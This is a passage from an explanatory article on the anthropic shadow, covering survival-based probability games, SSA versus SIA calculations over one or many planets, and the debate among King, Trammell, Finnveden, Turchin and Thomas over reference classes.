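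In a simple version of the game, for example, three-quarters of jars contain 20 percent red balls and the rest contain none, so the average chance of drawing red is 15 percent. In 1,000 games of 20 rounds, about 9 of the 750 players with dangerous jars survive, along with all 250 players with safe jars. If all 259 survivors draw again, about two of them die on average. If they keep the original estimate of 15 percent and take the fixed risk instead, about 26 die. Drawing again is a mistake for the nine players with dangerous jars, but they cannot tell that their jars are dangerous.

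The result does depend on the prior. If every jar contains at least 15 percent red balls, no run of green ones makes another draw safer than the 10 percent option. Howard made this point with a coin. If nobody could plausibly bias the coin to land heads 99 percent of the time, then even thirty heads in a row might not justify betting a life on the next toss. The same is true for someone who watched the tosses without being in danger.

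### Replacing death with powerless survival

In 2023, Christopher King generalized the argument from decisions. He imagined someone choosing a rule in advance for their future self to follow. In the ordinary case, a catastrophe kills that person. In the altered case, the person continues to exist but can do nothing, and every outcome has the same value as before. A dead person and a powerless one have the same effect on the world, so any rule has the same expected value in both cases. In the altered case, there is no anthropic shadow because the person always exists, so ordinary updating is best. It must therefore also be best when the catastrophe kills the person.

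In King's example, a player tosses a coin with sides marked zero and one, and dies if it lands on one. The player initially thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land on zero. Before each toss, the player states a probability p that the coin will land on one. A friend then receives 1,000 × (1 − (p − x)²) units of some benefit, where x is the result. The friend keeps the benefit even if the player dies, and the expected benefit is highest when p is the true probability.

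After seven zeros, a player who does not treat survival as evidence still gives the fair coin a probability of 1/2, and so states a 25 percent chance of death on the next toss. Calculated from the start of the game, the highest expected payoff comes from stating 1 in 258, which is also the answer from ordinary Bayesian updating. A fair coin has a 1 in 128 chance of landing on zero seven times in a row, so the player should now give it a probability of 1/129, with a 1/2 chance of death on the next toss if it is fair. Planning to state 25 percent would lower the friend's expected payoff by about 30 units in that round alone.

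One commenter objected that powerless survival might not be equivalent to death, because a powerless survivor might still feel things, and people's choices could depend on whether they expected a pleasant or a miserable afterlife. King answered that the powerless state begins only when all experience has ended, and that he had defined it to have the same value as death. This preserves the argument, but it makes the altered case little more than another description of dying.

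The same commenter proposed two rounds of Russian roulette with a revolver that holds one bullet and an unknown number of chambers. A player who survives the first round seems to learn nothing useful, because only survivors could use the information. King replied that the player has at least learned that there is more than one chamber. Survival is also evidence of a larger number of chambers. If the revolver was equally likely beforehand to have 2 chambers or 100, survival makes 100 about twice as probable as 2. Someone planning whether to play a second round should take this into account, because more of the players who reach that choice will have the 100-chamber revolver.

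The examples with guns, jars and coins all start with someone who exists before the danger and can plan for it, but no human existed before life on Earth began. In a discussion of the Doomsday Argument, King similarly acknowledged that he could not have reflected on a rule before he existed, and that he was unsure whether a hypothetical earlier self would have had the same priors. Jack and Jill's case needs no earlier self, so it bears more directly on ancient eruptions and impacts.

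### Repeated lucky escapes

Some people have used the shadow to interpret strange runs of luck. For example, a particle accelerator might break down every time someone tries to start it. If running the machine would destroy the world, observers would remain only where it had broken down, so repeated breakdowns might seem to be evidence that the machine is dangerous.

Suppose the machine has an even chance of breaking down at each of ten attempts, whether or not it is deadly. Survivors are certain to see ten breakdowns if it is deadly, and have a 1 in 1,024 chance of seeing them if it is harmless. But survival is certain if the machine is harmless and has a 1 in 1,024 chance if it is deadly. The two ratios cancel, so the breakdowns provide no evidence of danger.

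King argued that a long enough run of breakdowns would instead support a cause that made them likely. The cause could be as ordinary as a careless cleaning company, or some unknown mechanism that protects the world, which he called an "anthropic angel". He compared it to a forgetful person who keeps nearly losing a lucky hat, only for a coincidence to save it each time. After enough coincidences, the person should suspect that something is protecting the hat. A cause that has worked many times will probably work again, so further escapes should make people less worried about the next attempt. King allowed that some caution would still be reasonable if the protection might fail.

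Near misses are different because they can show how a disaster might happen. A commenter described a game in which the player dies only if several coins all land on one. With two coins, if each has sometimes landed on one but never both together, the player may have to conclude that the next toss has a 1 in 4 chance of being fatal. King agreed, but noted that the answer would be the same if two ones revealed a diamond in a box instead of killing the player. The estimate comes from what the player has learned about each coin, not from the player's inability to observe their own death.

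Another objection concerned a story about a world that summons heroes from elsewhere to fight an enemy it has already survived more than 1,000 times. If many worlds summon heroes at random, only those still fighting can do so, so a new hero learns less from the past victories than the inhabitants who lived through them. King agreed that the hero and the inhabitants should start from different priors, but thought that worlds with some reliable protection would still greatly outnumber those that had survived by luck.

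### Predictions from future survival

Other writers reason from future survival to the events that would make it possible. Karlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, assumes that futures full of observers contain most of the moments in which we might find ourselves. He infers that if advanced AI is close and likely to kill everyone, we should expect a smaller catastrophe to delay it. His main candidates are a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which would disrupt the supply of advanced chips, and a bioterrorist attack that people blame on AI. He presents this as a hypothesis that could be false. His argument depends on the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, a version of SSA that treats a person's present moment as a random draw from a class of such moments.

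Miller and Turchin call this kind of prediction a "future anthropic shadow", and distinguish it from the original claim about underestimating past risks. They start from quantum immortality, the idea that if quantum events split the world into branches, people should expect to find themselves in branches where they survive. In their thought experiment, someone guesses the tenth digit of π before going to sleep, and lives only if the guess is right or seven coins all land heads. The guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance, so a person who wakes up should be about 93 percent confident in the guess. If the sleeper is certain of waking up, it seems they should already be this confident before going to sleep, which is absurd.

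King's method avoids this result. If a friend were paid for the accuracy of the sleeper's forecast whether or not the sleeper woke, the best probability to state beforehand would be 10 percent. Waking up would justify raising it to 93 percent, but a person cannot update on survival before it happens. In a journal version of the article, Turchin and Miller (2025) conclude that combining quantum immortality with a high risk from AI requires people to reject or go beyond simple Bayesian reasoning. In the earlier version, they described the future shadow as hypothetically possible but not yet proved.

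Karlin's prediction also has a problem even on its own assumptions. He estimates that a conventional war over Taiwan would delay advanced AI by perhaps five years. In a comment on Karlin's essay, Turchin objected that the delay would have to produce enough additional observers to outweigh those who lived before the war. He thought this would take about 1,000 years at roughly the present level of civilisation.

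## Can a theory of self-location restore the shadow?

In a 2023 LessWrong post, Jessica Taylor worked through an example and concluded that SSA does not support the anthropic shadow if only one inhabited world exists. Taylor had started by assuming that it would. SSA looks more favorable to the shadow than SIA does, because it does not treat a person's existence as evidence for worlds with more observers.

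### One world after the Cold War

Some people say that surviving the Cold War is no evidence about the danger of nuclear war, since nobody would be alive to discuss the other outcome. Taylor imagines a single world where the latent risk of nuclear extinction is equally likely to be high or low. One billion people live in this world before a cold war may break out, which independently has a 50 percent chance of happening. If it does, it causes extinction with 99 percent probability in the high-risk case and 10 percent in the low-risk case. Another billion people live after that point unless humanity has gone extinct.

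The probability that a cold war happens and humanity survives it is 1/4 × 0.01 = 0.0025 with high risk and 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.225 with low risk. In either case, half of all the people who ever live come after the war, so SSA multiplies both numbers by 1/2. SIA multiplies both by one billion, the number of people living after the war. The odds are 90 to 1 for low risk under both. Someone who knows that the war is over should therefore lower the probability of high risk from 50 percent to about 1.1 percent, while the shadow argument would leave it at 50 percent.

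The agreement follows from how the two theories weigh a possible world. Let k be the number of observers in that world who have the same evidence as you, and N the number of observers in your reference class:

SIA weight = prior × k

SSA weight = prior × k / N

If N is the same in every world that your evidence leaves open, dividing by it doesn't change the relative probabilities of those worlds. Before people in Taylor's example learn when they live, the probability of high risk is 50 percent under SSA but 43.6 percent under SIA, because high-risk worlds have fewer people on average. Learning that the war is over rules out every world that ended with only one billion people, and the two theories then agree.

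Taylor also reports an argument from Michael Vassar. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. If such wars were very likely, most people would live after one and find evidence of mass death in their past, but we find none.

### More than one planet

The result changes if many planets share the same unknown risk. Suppose 100 planets each go through a cold war, and 99 of them die if the risk is high and 10 if it is low. SIA still gives odds of 90 to 1 for low risk. Under SSA with everyone in the reference class, the share of observers living after the war is 1 in 101 with high risk and 90 in 190 with low risk, so the odds fall to about 48 to 1. If the reference class contains only people living after the war, the odds are even, and survival provides no evidence.

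Trammell gave a smaller example in the discussion of Thomas's 2024 paper. Each planet has one observer in period 1, and another in period 2 if life survives. Under the risky hypothesis, each planet has an independent 50 percent chance of losing all its life between the periods. Under the safe hypothesis, life survives on every planet. The two hypotheses have equal priors.

With one planet, there is a 1/4 chance that the risky hypothesis is true and someone survives, and a 1/2 chance that the safe hypothesis is true and someone survives. Both surviving histories contain two observers, one of them in period 2. Both theories of self-location therefore give the risky hypothesis a probability of 1/3 for a period-2 observer. Similarly, someone who thought it equally likely that it rains on half of all days or never rains would, after one dry day, assign 1/3 to the first possibility.

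With two planets, the possible histories contain different numbers of observers:

| History | Prior | Observers in period 2 | All observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| Risky, both planets survive | 1/8 | 2 | 4 |
| Risky, one planet survives | 1/4 | 1 | 3 |
| Risky, neither survives | 1/8 | 0 | 2 |

A period-2 observer can now get three different answers:

- SIA gives the risky hypothesis a weight of 1/8 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, and the safe one 1/2 × 2 = 1. The probability of the risky hypothesis is still 1/3.
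- SSA over all observers gives weights of 1/8 × 2/4 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/48 and 1/2 × 2/4 = 12/48. The probability is 7/19, or about 0.37.
- SSA over period-2 observers only counts each history in full if it contains any such observer. The weights are 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8 and 1/2, so the probability is 3/7, or about 0.43.

For n planets, the last method gives (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) / (2 − 2⁻ⁿ), which approaches 1/2 as n grows:

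| Planets | SIA | SSA, all observers | SSA, period 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Very many | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A probability of 1/2 is the full anthropic shadow. With very many planets, somebody will almost certainly reach period 2 under either hypothesis, so the existence of survivors doesn't favor either one. A person who compares themselves only with other survivors learns nothing from having survived.

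### The dispute over the reference class

Trammell had first used a similar example, with a 10 percent risk instead of no risk, to show that SSA and SIA agree about a single planet over two periods. Finnveden replied that with two planets, the probability of the higher risk is about 0.385 under SSA and 0.357 under SIA. The results differ because safer hypotheses produce more observers in total, and SSA divides by that total.

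Finnveden found two ways to remove most or all of the gap. One is to add people to the reference class whose number doesn't depend on the hazard. Adding 100 such people in the two-planet table lowers the SSA figure from 0.368 to 0.334. The other is to let safe and risky planets exist side by side, with a separate coin toss deciding each planet's type. The number of observers elsewhere then doesn't depend on the type of one's own planet, so SSA gives 1/3, even if the class contains only period-2 observers. The full shadow therefore needs a hazard whose rate is unknown but similar everywhere. Vacuum decay, which depends on the laws of physics, fits better than supervolcanoes, which depend partly on a planet's own geology.

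Trammell accepted Finnveden's calculation but attributed the gap to the Doomsday Argument. In period 1, SSA over all observers already gives the risky hypothesis 3/5 with one planet, because early observers make up a larger share of a short history. With two planets it gives 17/29, or about 0.59, although Trammell's comment adds up the same terms to 5/8. Reaching period 2 then divides the odds of the risky hypothesis by 3 with one planet and by about 2.4 with two. A dry day divides the odds of a rainy climate by only 2. SSA followers therefore learn more from survival than from dry weather, whereas defenders of the shadow said we should learn less. SSA followers remain more pessimistic than SIA followers only because they started out more pessimistic.

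This explanation does not cover the reference class limited to people at the same stage of history, which does prevent people from learning from survival. Trammell first described the required reasoning as a separate principle, in which one chooses a time at random and then chooses among the worlds that have an observer at that time, keeping their original odds. Finnveden suggested that it might instead be SSA with a reference class that changes over time, and Trammell agreed. The two are not quite the same, because Trammell's principle gives 1/2 even with one planet, while SSA over period-2 observers gives 1/3 in that case and approaches 1/2 only when there are many planets.

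Neither Trammell nor Finnveden thought that Ćirković and colleagues had argued for such a class, and Finnveden noted that the 2010 paper mentions neither reference classes nor SSA. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford had already found that the shadow arises if there are many planets and we use this class, but he doubted that anyone could define the class outside a toy model. It would have to include aliens, and it is unclear which of them count as being at our stage. The criterion might be living 4.5 billion years into their planet's history, 3.7 billion years after life began there, or 100,000 years after language appeared.

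Crisford also applied a test from Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2010 paper. Bostrom held that scientifically respectable anthropic conclusions should not change much under different reasonable reference classes, and he rejected the Doomsday Argument because it needs a very inclusive class. Crisford argued that the shadow fails this test too, because it depends on a very exclusive reference class.

The choice can reverse the conclusion drawn from a record of one eruption in 11 periods. Suppose that many planets share the same P, and that each has one generation of equal size after every period until life there ends. SIA favours P = 1/11 over P = 1/2 by 72 to 1, as in the ordinary calculation. SSA applied to everyone who has lived so far divides this ratio by 5.6, because the safer planets have had 5.6 times as many inhabitants, and so favours P = 1/11 by about 13 to 1. SSA applied to the current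 generation alone favours P = 1/2 by 3.9 to 1, as does Moss's worm's-eye view.

Scott Alexander was less troubled by the choice of reference class. He thought Thomas had shown that the shadow does not follow without unusual assumptions, but that it might still hold with "about as much weirdness as all the other anthropic paradoxes". Strange reference classes seemed to him unavoidable in anthropic reasoning generally. Trammell expected that most people, on reflection, would find any principle that supports the shadow significantly stranger than SSA or SIA.

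One practical problem with the narrow class is that it can lead survivors to choose the option that destroys more planets on average. Suppose there are 1,000 planets in Trammell's example, and the survivors must choose between facing the same hazard again and accepting a fixed 20 percent risk of extinction. Survivors who give the risky hypothesis a probability of 1/2 put the danger of the hazard at 25 percent, so they choose the fixed risk. Those who give it 1/3 put the danger at about 17 percent and face the hazard again. Averaged over both hypotheses, facing the hazard again destroys 125 planets, while the fixed risk destroys 150.

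A defender could reply that people should also consider how many planets face the same choice: about 500 if the risky hypothesis is true and 1,000 if the safe one is. This correction leads people to the better choice, but it also removes the shadow's effect on what they do.

### Turchin's qualified observers

In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) argues for a narrow class on the grounds that people thinking about the anthropic shadow should treat themselves as random members of the group able to think about it, whom he calls qualified observers. This group excludes hunter-gatherers and medieval writers. A few people with the necessary mathematics lived in the 18th and 19th centuries, but Turchin treats the class as only about 50 years old. He uses this recent start to challenge Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who found little bias as long as observers could have appeared early in human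 history.

Turchin applies the same idea to nuclear war. An anthropic shadow could obscure the risk of nuclear war even if such a war would not kill everyone. A war would destroy universities and leave fewer scientists to discuss anthropic reasoning, so most such discussions would take place in worlds that had avoided one.

The strength of this effect depends on how many worlds there are. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is either 99 percent or 10 percent, and a war leaves only 1 percent as many qualified observers. With one world, those who find no war in their past should still favour the lower risk by 90 to 1. With many worlds that share the same risk, about half of all qualified observers would find no war in their past if the risk were high, and nearly all would if it were low, so SSA over this class favours the lower risk by only about 2 to 1. Turchin's class can therefore restore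 most of the shadow, but, like Crisford's, only if many worlds share the same risk.

Even with this reference class, Turchin thinks our survival provides some evidence about risk. Qualified observers have existed since the 1970s without a nuclear war, which he takes as evidence against a typical wait of only ten years before one occurs.

Turchin also answers the objection that SIA cancels the shadow. Suppose there are 10,000 planets where life has a 1 percent chance of surviving and ten where it is certain to survive. About 100 dangerous planets and ten safe ones will still have life, so a survivor probably lives on a dangerous planet. Critics of the shadow can accept this calculation. Dangerous planets were 1,000 times as common as safe ones at the start, but only ten times as common among planets where life survived. The remaining pessimism comes from the prior, meaning what we know about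 how common each kind of planet is. Turchin acknowledges that nobody has data on the real proportions, but cites simulations in which chance played a large role in keeping planets habitable.

His other two objections also concern the prior. First, every habitable planet may face some minimum level of danger. Asteroid impacts, for example, may have brought water to Earth and helped mammals replace the dinosaurs. Second, some dangers may accompany conditions that favour life. If life can spread between stars that are close together, crowded regions will have more inhabited planets but also more impacts. Turchin accepts that SIA is a strong argument against extreme claims, such as vacuum decay every 10,000 years, but thinks it leaves room for a weaker shadow.

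The title *A Pin and a Balloon* refers to what he calls anthropic fragility. In his toy example, a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core explodes with a half-life of 100 million years. The chance of escaping an explosion for 4.5 billion years is 1 in 2⁴⁵, or about 1 in 35 trillion. Survivors could still expect many millions of years before an explosion, enough time to settle other planets. But if fuel had been building up, a probe sent into the core might trigger an explosion, as a pin bursts an overinflated balloon. He worries about runaway warming for the same reason.

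The argument requires that the Earth has survived by luck. Planets with a reactor whose half-life was 200 million years would survive about six million times as often as those in the original example (Turchin says 500 million times). Unless such planets were extremely rare to begin with, a survivor should expect to live on one of them.

### Matching beliefs to known chances

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, rejects a step that SSA needs to produce either the Doomsday Argument or the many-planet shadow. His argument begins with the Principal Principle, David Lewis's rule that people should usually match their beliefs to the chances they know. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair should usually give heads a probability of 1/2. Thomas argues that the rule applies to people in ordinary circumstances, who know who and when they are, but not to an imagined person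 who has no idea which of the world's inhabitants they are.

If a person's evidence picks out one individual and one time in each possible world it leaves open, the person's probability for an outcome should equal the outcome's known chance given what the person knows about the world.

Thomas's main target is the Doomsday Argument. In his example, humanity has an even chance of ending after 100 billion people or after 100 quadrillion, and you learn that you are the 70 billionth. The Doomsday Argument gives even odds before you learn this and a million to one in favour of the short history afterwards. Thomas says the odds should be even after you learn your birth rank, so someone who knew nothing about their own position should have favoured the long history by a million to one. This result doesn't trouble him, because nobody is ever in that position and we have few reliable intuitions about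 it.

The principle also answers the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes on Monday, and if a fair coin lands tails she wakes again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. If she learns that it is Monday, she knows exactly where she is in both the heads and tails worlds, so heads should have a probability of 1/2. The same is true if she learns only that it is Monday after heads or Tuesday after tails. Before she learns anything, the three possible awakenings must therefore be equally probable, and heads has a probability of 1/3. SIA gives the same answer, but Thomas does not rely on it.

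The 2021 paper does not discuss the anthropic shadow, but Thomas applied the principle to it in 2024 to support the claim that Jill, the Martian, should estimate the eruption rate from the Earth's record. Eruptions affect how many people live on Earth, so SSA could lead Jill to give an eruption a probability different from its known chance. Thomas holds that she should treat an eruption with a known chance like a coin toss, because she knows who she is.

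The same reasoning gives the risky hypothesis a probability of 1/3 for a period-2 observer in Trammell's example, however many planets there are, because the survival of the observer's own planet favours the safe hypothesis by 2 to 1. With many planets, SSA over period-2 observers cancels this evidence. It treats "I am on this planet" as twice as probable under the risky hypothesis, because there are then half as many period-2 observers. Thomas's principle doesn't allow this cancellation. Strictly, the principle covers only known chances, and whether planets are risky may not be a matter of chance. But Thomas suggests that our ordinary judgements of what is plausible also assume that we know who we are.

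A defender of the shadow can reject the principle, but Thomas warns that ordinary reasoning about chances would then be "hostage to an analysis of the downstream effects of coin-flips" on population. Suppose the toss of a fair coin long ago determined whether the inhabitants of 999 planets would survive to the present. The people on another planet were never in danger and do not know the result. Under SSA with everyone alive now in the reference class, they should assign odds of 1,000 to 1 that the others died, even though they know the coin was fair.

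Accepting the principle has a drawback too. A large enough universe may contain exact or near duplicates of us and our surroundings, so that our evidence does not single out one person. If the long history in the Doomsday example consisted of a million groups of duplicates, each matching the 100 billion people of the short one, Thomas's theory would make us extremely confident in the long history. He accepts this result, and notes that ordinary coin tosses are unaffected as long as they do not change the expected number of duplicates. The result does not support the anthropic shadow, because more of our duplicates would survive in a universe where catastrophes were rare.
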